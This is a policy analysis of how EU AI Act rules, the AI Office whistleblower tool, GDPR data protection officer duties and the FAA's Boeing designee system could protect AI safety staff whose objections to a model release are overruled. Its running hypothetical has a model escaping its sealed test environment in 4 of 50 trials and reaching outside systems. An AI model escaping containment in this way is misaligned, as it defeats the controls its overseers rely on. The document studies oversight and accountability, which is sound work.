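The AI Act states the duties broadly. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out the details, and companies can choose to follow it to show that they comply. Its Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk.

A company that signs this chapter promises to proceed with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The company sets the criteria and applies them, so management can still overrule an evaluation lead by deciding that a risk she considers too high is acceptable. But it then has to defend that decision to the AI Office in a document called a Model Report. The report must include:

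- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, with the safety margin the company used
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would stop holding
- a description of how the company decided to proceed
- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation

The description of the decision must cover whether outside parties, including independent evaluators, influenced it. The Code does not require the same for the company's own safety staff. A company could therefore report an evaluation result in full but omit that the person who ran the evaluation had advised against release.

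The company must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, but it must provide an interim version with its justification for the release without delay. In either case, the Office may not see management's reasons until release day. It receives the company's general safety framework earlier, but that document describes procedures and need not include results for a particular model.

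Under the Code, the company must update the report after release if something seriously undermines its justification, such as a near miss. Incidents have separate reporting deadlines, and a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning of the model's role. The Hugging Face intrusion, which California did not require OpenAI to report, seems to be such a breach.

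Companies must keep descriptions of their evaluations, with the results, for at least 10 years after release, and incident records for at least five. They must also keep track of "key decisions" in their risk assessment so they can show them to the AI Office on request. A decision to release a model against the evaluation lead's advice ought to count as one. However, the Code sets no explicit retention period for these decision records and does not require them to mention objections. It also lets the company compile the material after the Office asks, and an account that managers write a year later is much weaker evidence than a memo written at the time.

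The public gets even less information. Companies publish summaries of their Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. These summaries need only describe the results at a high level, and companies may remove sensitive commercial information.

### Staff challenge and retaliation in the Code

The Code asks signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture" and lists signs of one: staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk, those who assess risks are independent enough to do so without bias, employees say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and the company acts appropriately on internal reports and tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year.

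The last item on the list is that the company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks, provided they have reasonable grounds to believe the information. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, negative evaluations and a hostile work environment. The passage suits the evaluation lead because it applies even if no law has been broken. It also mentions people who publish such information, though it is unclear whether this covers publishing to anyone other than the authorities.

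These are only examples of indicators, and they are joined by "and/or", so a company that punished one employee could still point to its surveys and annual notices as signs of a healthy culture. The chapter also gives a dismissed employee no remedy.

The Code's provisions on responsibility may help staff more in ordinary times. A company can satisfy them by, among other things, assigning systemic risk monitoring to an executive who doesn't also run research or product development, and having someone report to the board on whether the safeguards are adequate. Safety staff then have a senior manager whose job doesn't depend on shipping the model, although this manager still works for the company.

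### Who signed, and what signing changes

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, Euronews (2025) reported. The European Commission's list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code restricts innovation.

Meta still has to comply with the Act, and the Commission can send it an Article 91 request. But Meta has not promised to write the Model Report described above or to follow the passage on retaliation. It can try to show in some other way that it assesses and mitigates systemic risk.

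CSET expects companies that sign the Code to have less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that they could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Still, lighter scrutiny would be a drawback for safety staff, because a finding that isn't in the standard report only comes out if an official asks further questions.

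### The anonymous inbox

The AI Office opened its AI Act Whistleblower Tool in November 2025 for people with a professional connection to an AI developer. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among them. A contractor who runs evaluations can therefore use the tool, although SB 53 would not protect that person as a covered employee.

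A reporter can write in any official EU language and attach documents, and receives a secure inbox. The European Commission says that officials can send follow-up questions there and the reporter can answer without giving a name. Follow-up questions matter for technical findings, because an official can conclude little from a claim that a model escaped in 4 of 50 trials without knowing how engineers set up the test. The Office confirms receipt within 7 working days and tells the reporter within 14 whether the case falls within its powers. It reports back on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

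The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) explains in its guide that the Office can assess a concern whether or not the report describes a breach of law, and that the channel also takes information about activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust.

People without a professional connection can use a separate European Commission complaint form, but they must identify themselves and cannot use it for breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties on general-purpose models. A journalist who received a leaked safety memo would need another way to bring it to the Office.

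Anonymity may also weaken if the Commission acts on a report. After the Commission sends a company its preliminary findings, the July regulation lets the company ask for access to the file. The company receives the documents that the findings mention, with confidential information removed. A few of its outside lawyers and experts can see the whole unredacted file but are not allowed to share it with the company.

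The regulation also treats anyone who voluntarily supplied documents for formal proceedings as having agreed to this access, and it has no separate rule for whistleblowers. Read literally, it could let the company's lawyers see a memo that an employee had attached to a report. The Commission can withhold documents in exceptional cases where disclosure would do too much harm to the person who supplied them, and it would presumably do so for a whistleblower. An employee might still hesitate to attach a memo that only four people had received, because it could reveal who sent the report.

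### How the Directive protects reporters

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower law, Directive 2019/1937, to people who report infringements of the Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*). This protection took effect on 2 August 2026.

Koivula and Koch, who wrote a guide to the Directive for AI staff, explain that an employee is protected if they had reasonable cause to believe that the information they reported was true and showed a breach, even if investigators later find none. Attempts to get around the law also count as breaches. The employee can report to an authority without first using the company's internal channel.

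If the employer then dismisses, demotes or reassigns the employee, or damages their reputation, the employer must prove that this had nothing to do with the report. An employee who wins can get their job back with full back pay. Unlike SB 53, the Directive also protects public disclosure in limited cases, for example if an authority has not responded appropriately within three months or if the employee reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public interest.

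A whistleblower's report does not have to meet a casualty threshold. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that a model with systemic risk has inadequate cybersecurity, a breach of Article 55. An evaluation lead could similarly argue that releasing a model with unexplained escapes breaches the duty to mitigate systemic risk.

The evaluation lead must still reasonably believe there is a breach for the Directive to protect her. The inbox accepts warnings about dangers that break no law, but the Directive does not protect a person who sends one. Koivula and Koch also think it is unclear whether the Directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. The Directive does not override lawyer-client confidentiality, so if management had asked her to send her advice through a lawyer, passing on that document would be risky.

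Protection against retaliation also depends on how each EU country wrote the Directive into its own law, and a 2024 Commission report found that several needed to improve that protection. Before the AI Office opened its inbox, Koivula and Koch expected reporting to a national authority to give the strongest protection. The Commission has since said that the Directive covers reports of AI Act breaches made from 2 August 2026, but a dismissed employee would still rely on the national version of the law.

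### Staff employed in the United States

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are American companies, and many of their safety staff work in the United States. Koivula and Koch say that the Directive covers a person only if EU law governs their professional relationship with the company. Regardless of citizenship, someone who works in San Francisco under an Irish contract would qualify, but a colleague with an ordinary Californian contract would not.

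US staff can still send a report. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* cites Koch as noting that US regulators also accept tips from abroad, though they have limited power to protect the senders. AIWI adds that US-based employees may qualify for protection from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, but only through a separate procedure. SB 53 is little help because its list of protected recipients doesn't include foreign regulators.

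If the employer has signed the Code, a US employee could cite its passage on retaliation in an argument with managers, because the passage has no geographic limit. The AI Office could also treat retaliation in California as a sign of a poor risk culture, but neither of these would get a fired employee their job back.

### The eight months without protection

From the inbox's opening in November 2025 until 2 August 2026, even staff in Europe had no automatic protection for reporting a breach of the AI Act. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning that employees who broke a non-disclosure agreement by reporting had no legal protection against retaliation by their employer. Some reports might have qualified for protection under older rules, and Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025) lists product safety,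 consumer protection, personal data and information security as possible grounds. But an employee reporting a containment failure would have had to work out which category it belonged to and bear the risk of getting it wrong.

During the same period, the AI Office could not compel companies to answer. It could engage with them only informally until 2 August, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* An OpenAI employee in Europe who wanted to report the irregular activity that the company detected in May 2026 would have been safest waiting until August, by which time the Hugging Face intrusion had already happened.

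### The first requests

The Commission quickly used its new powers to send information requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, a spokesman confirmed on 26 August 2026 (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The requests concerned safety, security and how the companies train their models, and they followed several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

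The Commission has not named the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the Commission did not send requests to some developers because officials had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Kurs' *More than 30 AI companies were covered by the European Commission's first inspections* reports that the Commission confirmed recent contacts with OpenAI and Anthropic about cybersecurity but did not say whether either had received a request.

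Article 91 attaches its warning about fines to formal requests, so the developers of the most capable models may have been under less legal pressure to give complete answers if they answered questions only in informal talks. None of these reports mentions a question about disagreement among staff, but the requests are not public.

The AI Office also has to read the replies. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety* puts its safety staff at 40, a little over one for each company that received a request. The office can hire outside experts, but so few staff may not have time to look for an objection that nobody has told them about.

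There is even less evidence about the inbox. The Commission's page for the tool gives no usage figures, so outsiders can't tell whether staff trust it.

### The test example in Europe

Suppose the evaluation lead's company has signed the Code and plans to offer the new model in the EU. Her 50 trials are part of the company's systemic-risk assessment, so the Model Report must include the 4 escapes. If the company picks five of the 50 runs at random as samples, there is about a 65 percent chance that none of them is an escape. The Code partly corrects for this by requiring the company to add any run that materially affects how a reader would understand the risk, and a run in which the model reached outside systems surely does.

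Management must then explain in writing why it considers an 8 percent escape rate acceptable. This gives the evaluation lead some leverage even before anyone outside the company reads the explanation, because whoever drafts it needs an answer to her objection. Managers who have only told her that the launch date is fixed may find that hard to put in writing. But management can leave her advice to delay out of the report, and the AI Office may not receive the report until release day.

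If she uses the inbox two weeks before the launch, the Office learns of the escapes while it can still prevent the launch. But it has 14 working days, or nearly three weeks, just to tell her whether it can handle the case. To block the launch, it would need to act much faster and find both an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach, and four escapes that harmed nobody may not be enough. The Office is more likely to request information or call the company, which might then postpone the launch because it knows the regulator is watching.

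She could also help the Office use its document powers by giving it the date and title of her memo. Officials would then know what to request and could check the company's reply against what she told them. They could partly protect her by asking for all the papers on the release decision, so that the request doesn't point to one author.

If she works in Paris under a French contract, the company would have to prove that any later demotion was unrelated to her report. The Directive would not protect her job if she works in California under a Californian contract, although she could still send the same report to the same inbox.

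The company could most easily limit what the AI Office sees by deciding that the trials were not a relevant evaluation. It might blame a badly configured test environment, conclude that the escapes are not evidence about the model, and leave the trials out of the Model Report. The Office would then have no reason to ask about them unless someone who had seen the results, such as the evaluation lead, told it they existed.

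## Data protection officers in Europe: disagreement recorded in the assessment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer than the AI Act to requiring companies to record internal dissent. Since May 2018, many organisations that handle personal data have had to appoint a data protection officer, who advises them on the law and checks that they follow it. If a company rejects the officer's advice on a risky project, under official guidance it should record its reasons in the project's risk assessment, which a regulator can demand.

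### The written-reasons rule

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a company to carry out an impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. Typical cases are large-scale use of health data, systematic monitoring of a public place, and automated profiling that leads to decisions with legal effects. In the assessment, the company describes the processing, considers whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and precautions. The company must seek advice from its data protection officer, if it has one.

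The rule on disagreement comes from the *Guidelines on Data Protection Officers (‘DPOs’)* (WP243, 2016), issued by the Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body of European data protection authorities. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), endorsed the guidelines. Under the guidelines, if a company disagrees with its officer, the assessment "should specifically justify in writing why the advice has not been taken into account". For disagreements outside an impact assessment, the guidelines recommend recording the reasons only as good practice.

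| | What the GDPR requires | What the guidelines add |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The company must seek the officer's advice on the assessment (Article 35) | The company should also ask whether its decision to go ahead complies with the law |
| Disagreement | No specific rule | The company should justify in writing why it did not follow the advice |
| Access to management | The officer reports directly to the highest level of management (Article 38) | The officer should be able to put a dissenting opinion to top management and to whoever makes the decision |
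| Protection | The company may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job (Article 38) | A delayed promotion, or even a threat, can count as a penalty |
| Contact with the authority | The officer cooperates with the authority and may consult it (Article 39) | The company may not instruct the officer on whether to consult it |

A company that gives no written reasons has therefore ignored guidance, but that alone does not breach the GDPR. However, the working party bases its rule on written reasons on Article 24, which requires companies to be able to show that they comply. An authority could treat a missing explanation as a sign that the company cannot show it dealt with the risk properly.

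### How the disagreement reaches the authority

Under Article 58, a data protection authority can order a company to hand over any information the authority needs for its work. If the company has followed the guidelines, an official who requests the assessment also receives the officer's advice and management's answer, even if the official did not know that anyone had objected. The AI Office has no standard place to look for such disagreements.

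The authority can also learn of a project before it starts, because Article 36 requires a company to consult it if the assessment shows a high risk that the company cannot sufficiently reduce. The authority then has up to eight weeks to respond, or fourteen in complex cases, and it can ban the processing. However, the company decides whether the remaining risk is high. If the officer thinks it is and management disagrees, the company does not consult the authority, and the written reasons stay in the company's files until somebody asks for them.

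The officer can contact the authority without waiting for that, because Article 39 makes the officer the authority's contact point and allows the officer to consult it on any matter where appropriate. Officers have a duty of confidentiality, but the Article 29 Working Party states that this does not stop them from asking the authority for advice. Like the privacy officer at Homeland Security, who could report to Congress, they can lawfully contact an outside body as part of their job.

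### Two court rulings on dismissal and conflicts of interest

The EU Court of Justice has interpreted the officer's position in two German cases. German law is stricter than the GDPR because an employer needs a serious reason, or "just cause", to dismiss an officer it is legally required to appoint, even for reasons unrelated to data protection.

In *Leistritz* (2022), a company dismissed its data protection officer when it outsourced the work in a reorganisation. The court held that the GDPR forbids only dismissals and penalties connected with the officer's tasks. Countries may add stronger protection, as Germany did, as long as it doesn't keep someone in the post who lacks the necessary skills or fails to do the job. An officer who loses the post in a supposed reorganisation soon after giving an unwelcome opinion is better protected in Germany than in a country that relies on the GDPR alone.

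In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), a company removed its data protection officer, citing a conflict of interest because he also chaired the works council, which represents employees. The court ruled that a conflict may exist if an officer's other role involves deciding why and how the company processes personal data, since the officer would then be checking their own decisions. It left national courts to judge each case on its facts.

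That condition matters for a record of dissent because an objection is more credible if the person who made it had no part in the decision. An AI company that wanted a comparable officer would have trouble giving the role to a head of safety who also votes on releases.

### What the 2023 survey found

The best evidence on how officers fare in practice is the EDPB's *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). Twenty-five authorities investigated the role during 2023, most of them with a shared questionnaire. They contacted 61,962 organisations and officers and received 17,490 completed replies.

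Only 2,382 of those replies, or 14 percent, came from officers. The rest came from the organisations that employ them, which the EDPB warns may have described their own compliance too favourably. Some national authorities formally investigated a handful of organisations, while others sent anonymous surveys to thousands. The formal investigations produced more favourable answers about compliance, possibly because respondents were less frank when the regulator knew who they were.

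The EDPB's press release, *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), called the results encouraging. Most officers reported that organisations consulted them in most cases and that their opinions were "followed quite well".

The full report is less cheerful about the parts that matter for leverage:

- In four countries, at least 30 percent of respondents said that nobody expected the officer to report to top management, although Article 38 requires it. The most common frequency across Europe was once or twice a year.
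- Monitoring impact assessments was the required task that officers were least likely to have. The median across countries was about 70 percent of respondents, and in one country it was 31 percent.
- The share reporting that an officer had suffered dismissal or another penalty for doing the job ranged from zero to 4.35 percent, depending on the country.
- Fewer than half of the officers worked full time in the role (a median of 46 percent), and up to 15 authorities saw likely conflicts of interest or risks to independence.

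An earlier EDPB study of public bodies that use cloud services found that officers were mostly not closely involved in impact assessments. An officer who sees an assessment only after the important choices are made can still object, but acting on the objection will be expensive.

The low figure for dismissals is only partly reassuring, because employers supplied most of the answers and an officer who never objects gives the employer no reason to retaliate. One authority suggested that officers who depend on management for their budget might hesitate to criticise it for fear of cuts.

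### A form without a field for rejected advice

The EDPB has since drafted a standard form for impact assessments, its *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026). It adopted the draft in March 2026 and took comments until 9 June. In Section 5.1, companies record the officer's advice and explain how they have implemented it. The form has no field for advice that the company rejected, and the box for justifying the final decision is optional. In the next field, however, companies are asked to explain why if they chose not to involve the people whose data they process.

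CEDPO (2026), a confederation of data protection officers' associations, asked the EDPB to fix this by adding a field for any decision not to follow the officer's advice and the reasons for it. It argued that the field would also make clear that the company, not the officer, is responsible for the final choice. Not all officers seem to consider this a priority. The data protection officers of several EU institutions made sixteen detailed comments on the draft in their *Response to the Public Consultation of the European Data Protection Board* (2026) but did not request such a field. They suggested marking which parts of an assessment are suitable for publication, since publishing all of it could compromise security.

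The form's wording may soon matter more, because the EDPB expects national authorities to adopt the final version or make their own forms compatible with it. Using it was still voluntary when the law firm Matheson wrote *EDPB adopts common DPIA template*, but the firm noted that a proposed EU law, the Digital Omnibus, could eventually make a standard form compulsory. Companies fill in the boxes a form contains, so a compulsory version without CEDPO's field could weaken the written-reasons rule even if the guidelines stayed the same.

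### Deterrence or softer advice

Writing a paragraph of reasons takes a company very little effort, so the rule can deter managers only if they expect someone to read the paragraph. The EDPB cites an estimate that more than 700,000 organisations in Europe have registered officers, and authorities can read only a small fraction of those organisations' assessments.

The recorded objection becomes more damaging to the company if something goes wrong. When an authority sets a fine, the GDPR requires it to consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent, and a written warning that management rejected is strong evidence of either. The EDPB's guide to the draft form, *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026), says that a responsible official, such as the chief executive, must formally approve the assessment. That official can't easily claim later not to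 have known about the objection it contains.

It is harder to find a company that was penalised for overruling its officer. The Dutch data protection authority came close in 2022, when it fined the national tax administration €3.7 million over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Part of the fine was for waiting more than a year to ask the data protection officer about the impact assessment, which breached a binding duty to ask. An organisation that asks promptly, disagrees and records a plausible reason has met that duty. To penalise it, an authority would have to show that the processing was unlawful or the assessment inadequate.

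The rule also gives both sides a reason to settle their differences before anything goes into the file. Managers would rather not have an objection on record, and an officer who works with them all year may prefer a compromise to a formal dispute. Sometimes they agree on a safer project, as the law intends. At other times they only soften the officer's advice, changing "the company must not proceed" to "the company should consider further safeguards".

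If organisations follow their officers' opinions "quite well", the survey can't show whether this is because the officers are persuasive or because they have learned to give advice that managers will accept. Comparing officers' first drafts with the advice in the final assessments would help to answer this, as would comparing Germany, where officers are hard to dismiss, with countries where they have weaker protection. The claim that written reasons deter managers from overruling advice remains plausible but unproven. Requiring written reasons probably deters managers most when they have no good reason to give, because those with a respectable argument can simply write it down.

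### If the rule covered AI developers

The GDPR already applies to AI companies when they process personal data, but a model escaping its test environment is mainly a security problem and may not involve personal data. Suppose an equivalent law covered AI model safety and the evaluation lead held the officer's post.

The company would have to ask for her advice as part of its assessment. Her account of the escapes and her advice to delay would go into the assessment, along with management's answer. A regulator who requested the assessment a year later would find the dispute without a tip-off, but the model would have been on sale all that time.

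The company would have to consult the regulator before release only if management accepted her view that the remaining risk was high. Consultation could delay the release by two or three months, which gives management a strong incentive to rate the risk as acceptable. If it did so, she could contact the regulator herself, and the company could not lawfully forbid this. Unlike an anonymous reporter, she would be doing a recognised part of her job, and a regulator with the powers in Article 58 could stop the release.

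The company could not lawfully dismiss or demote her for this. If it used a pretext, she might have to prove the real reason, because Article 38, unlike the EU's whistleblower Directive, doesn't shift the burden of proof to the employer.

Management could most easily get around the rule by following only part of her advice. On the EDPB's draft form, it could truthfully report that engineers are investigating the escapes and leave out that she wanted them to finish before the release. With the field that CEDPO proposed, it would have to say that it had refused the delay and why. Management could still press her beforehand to recommend an investigation without saying it should finish before the release, and if she agreed, the form would show no disagreement.

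## Boeing and the FAA: company engineers who answer to the regulator

A European data protection officer can object to a project, but the company still decides whether to go ahead. Some Boeing engineers can do more, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets them inspect aircraft, approve designs and witness tests on its behalf. Boeing pays them, but while they do this work their duty is to the FAA.

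The arrangement is called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Congress first allowed the government to delegate such work in the 1920s, and a 2005 rule let whole organisations apply to do it. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* reports that Boeing received its authorization in 2009 and had more than 1,000 employees in the role, known as unit members. When unit members act for the FAA, they are legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it. Boeing must give them enough authority to do the work and keep their other duties from interfering with it.

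Before Boeing delivers an aircraft to an airline, the aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it meets the technical standards. If the unit member responsible for that check finds that the aircraft falls short, Boeing can't lawfully treat the finding as advice, but it still decides the unit member's salary.

### What investigators found after the 737 MAX crashes

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* notes that investigators tied both crashes to MCAS, an automated flight-control system new to the 737 line. Majority staff of the House Transportation Committee investigated for 18 months, and the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers,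 a lack of transparency by its management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

The staff documented several cases in which Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA failed to give it information that could have made the aircraft safer. Business Jet Traveler reported that in some instances an employee raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design adequately. These employees had a formal role with the regulator, but that alone was not enough to get their concerns to the FAA. The staff also criticised Boeing for withholding information it had no legal duty to share, and argued for a disclosure requirement.

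Technical staff at the FAA did not always prevail, even when they knew of a problem. The committee reported that FAA managers had overruled their own experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). So outside leverage can also fail because of decisions made inside the regulator.

The majority staff wrote for one party, but the FAA had made its own allegations a month earlier, in August 2020. The FAA (2020) proposed penalties of $1.25 million, alleging that Boeing managers had put undue pressure on FAA designees at the company's South Carolina plant or interfered with their work. Most of that sum, $1,066,655, was for an alleged flaw in how Boeing had structured the programme.

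### The 2020 Act's rules on interference

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It added section 44742 to Title 49 of the US Code, which makes it unlawful for a supervisor at a manufacturer of large airliners to interfere with a unit member's work for the FAA. Each violation carries a civil penalty for the supervisor, under the general scale for aviation offences. The section also preserves the FAA's power to act against the company.

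The official text on govinfo defines interference narrowly. It covers "blatant or egregious statements or behavior, such as harassment, beratement, or threats" if a reasonable person would conclude that the supervisor intended to influence the unit member improperly. It also covers other duties that conflict with the FAA work. The definition plainly covers a manager who shouts at a unit member to sign, but it might not cover one who gives her a poor review six months later.

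A unit member must promptly report interference to an office the company designates. The company then investigates and sends the FAA the report, its findings and a description of any action it took in response. The FAA should therefore learn of every reported case, although the first account it receives may come from the company that employs the accused manager.

Unit members can speak to the FAA themselves instead of relying on that account. Under section 44736(f), also on govinfo, neither the company nor the FAA may prohibit a unit member from "communicating with, or seeking the advice of" FAA staff. The 2020 Act also requires the FAA to assign its own specialists as advisers to unit members at large manufacturers. The advisers must stay in contact with the members and monitor their work, so a member with a concern should already know someone at the agency she can call without having to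 decide to become a whistleblower.

Since January 2022, the Act has also required the FAA to approve new unit members who work for companies that design aircraft (section 44741, govinfo), and the FAA may not hand that decision back to the company. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to fill the role with people who will defer to management, though the company still selects the candidates.

The public sees much less. The FAA generally can't release safety reports that companies submit voluntarily unless it first removes anything likely to identify who submitted them. Section 44742 doesn't require the FAA to publish reports of interference.

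### Two engineers who won their argument

A dispute that began in 2022 shows how the new rules can work and where they may fall short. Two Boeing engineers in the unit insisted that the company redo some analysis on its 777 and 787 aircraft to account for a new FAA advisory. According to their union's account in the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing retaliated against its own engineers working for FAA, union says* (2024), the FAA backed them after six months of argument, and Boeing had to redo the work.

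The union, SPEEA, says both engineers then received identical negative evaluations. It also says their manager admitted giving them low ratings at the request of managers on the 777 and 787 programmes, who had to have the analysis redone. One engineer left. The other complained through Boeing's internal reporting system, and company staff told him his complaint "did not meet the legal threshold of interference", The Columbian reported.

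Boeing disputes this, telling BNN Bloomberg (2024) that its investigators reviewed documents, interviewed more than a dozen witnesses and found no evidence of retaliation or interference. Boeing had sent the FAA a report on the matter. The union, SPEEA, filed a labour complaint to get the report for the remaining engineer's appeal (SPEEA, 2024). Boeing replied that the process was confidential and that it could share the report only with the FAA, according to Nordot.

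If the union is right, the engineers had leverage over the aircraft but little protection for their careers. The duty to report interference also produced a document that the alleged victim couldn't read. Outsiders would need more evidence to tell which side is right, but Boeing's reliance on the legal threshold suggests that the statute's narrow definition matters in practice.

### The expert panel of February 2024

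The Act also ordered an outside review of how well the system worked at Boeing, by a panel of 24 people from NASA, the FAA, unions, airlines and other companies, along with independent experts. The panel could vote by majority to enter Boeing's premises, inspect unredacted records and interview employees. The Act required the FAA to publish the panel's report within five days of receiving it, with any dissenting views attached. Publishing those dissents is close to the mandatory publication of overruled findings, but it applied to the reviewers rather than to Boeing's engineers.

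The panel met from March 2023 to February 2024. It read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys by Boeing and two unions, and held more than 250 interviews, each at least an hour long, with employees of Boeing and the FAA. It published 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

In 2021, Boeing had moved administration of the unit away from its design engineers and business units. The panel found that this had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation but had not removed them, particularly in decisions on salary and furloughs. Some unit members said that after they raised concerns about interference, their managers treated them differently or gave them new assignments they had not asked for. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. A company supervisor with authority over a unit member's pay and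 career could also take part in the annual audit of that member's work for the FAA.

Employees also doubted that Boeing's internal reporting system, "Speak Up", was anonymous. They preferred to take concerns to their managers, but the panel couldn't verify that anyone recorded and resolved those concerns systematically. Some managers could end up investigating a report from within their own chain of command. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to have a similar internal channel, which employees may also distrust.

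As a side effect, the rules made some employees hesitant to discuss compliance with unit members, and people sometimes perceived a heated technical argument as interference. That could leave a unit member out of early conversations, when a design is easiest to change.

FAA staff also told the panel that agency managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled unit members and the FAA's own oversight team without consulting them. The committee had made a similar complaint in 2020. The panel recommended that FAA managers consult the oversight team before deciding a disputed position, but it didn't recommend that they also consult the unit members.

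The panel had good evidence of how retaliation could happen but weak evidence of how often it does. It used mainly qualitative methods, and Boeing did not provide the figures the panel requested on whether the company's reforms were working. Confidentiality agreements kept proprietary information out of the report, and some interviewees said that Boeing's legal department had briefed them beforehand. The briefing may have made them more guarded and so led the panel to understate the problem. The FAA accepted all 53 recommendations, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

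### The 2025 penalties and how the case ended

On 12 September 2025, the FAA (2025) proposed fines of $3,139,319 against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. During that period, the expert panel was at work, and a section of fuselage called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA said it had found hundreds of quality violations at Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, Washington, and at a subcontractor's factory in Kansas, and that Boeing had sought airworthiness certificates for two aircraft that were not fit to fly.

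The FAA also found that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed a unit member to sign off on a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The member had already determined that the aircraft did not meet the standards. Congress had banned interference nearly three years earlier, if not more.

Boeing paid the full amount in January 2026. The payment became public only on 2 September, when the FAA confirmed it to Reuters, whose report BNN Bloomberg published as *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026). In the report, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who led a Senate investigation of Boeing, calls such fines "easily absorbed as the cost of doing business". The FAA responded that it had used its maximum penalty authority.

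The case is only partial evidence that the 2020 rules work. The FAA learned of the pressure, but in its announcement it didn't explain how it found out, whether the unit member gave in, or how much of the fine was for the interference. The FAA fined the company and announced no penalty for the employee who applied the pressure. The Act's personal penalty would apply only if that employee was a supervisor.

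The FAA's control over production and certificates probably worried Boeing more than the fine. After the blowout, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft and limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 a month, a cap that lasted until October 2025, according to Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026). The FAA had also taken back some of Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates. In July 2026 the FAA agreed to let Boeing issue them again for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, saying that months of review had shown consistent production quality, according to HotNews.ro's *Boeing a plătit o amendă de 3,1 milioane de dolari*. That finding is weak evidence about whether unit members feel freer to refuse a signature.

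### What would carry over to AI companies

A unit member's refusal to sign matters because Boeing needs the certificate. Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act requires a company to obtain one before releasing a general-purpose model. The European Commission can block a release with an emergency order, but it has to find a reason to intervene, whereas Boeing has to show that its aircraft complies. Without a certificate requirement, an AI safety employee with the same legal status as a unit member could not block a release by refusing to sign.

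Aviation also has detailed standards. The engineers in the 777 and 787 dispute could point to an FAA advisory, and the FAA could decide whether Boeing's analysis had to reflect it. No comparable AI standard specifies how often a model may escape a test environment before it is unfit for release. Without one, a regulator would have to choose between the safety employee's judgement and her managers' judgement. The company's own published framework could fill that gap only if it made specific promises.

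Timing would be another problem. The two engineers waited six months for the FAA to settle their dispute, and an AI company could release a model less than six months after its final tests.

Other parts of the system could be applied to AI companies without a certificate or a complete set of standards. A law could forbid AI companies to block designated safety staff from talking to a regulator, give those staff a named adviser there, and require companies to report interference. The regulator would need people who understand the tests, and even the FAA has struggled to keep experienced people to oversee Boeing.

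Critics could reasonably object that such a law would give a company's own employees a public job they can't do independently. Boeing's record supports that objection, since pressure on these employees continued after Congress had banned it. The company could also present a designated employee's signature as the regulator's approval. A stronger law would take pay and promotion decisions away from the managers whose products the employee judges, or use outside evaluators. It would also define interference to include a bad performance review or an unwanted transfer.

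### The test example with a designated employee

Suppose the law made the evaluation lead a designated representative of an AI regulator, and the company needed a certificate to release its model. Under one standard, a company may not sell a model that has escaped a sealed environment until engineers have explained the cause. The lead has recorded 4 unexplained escapes in 50 runs, so she refuses to certify the model.

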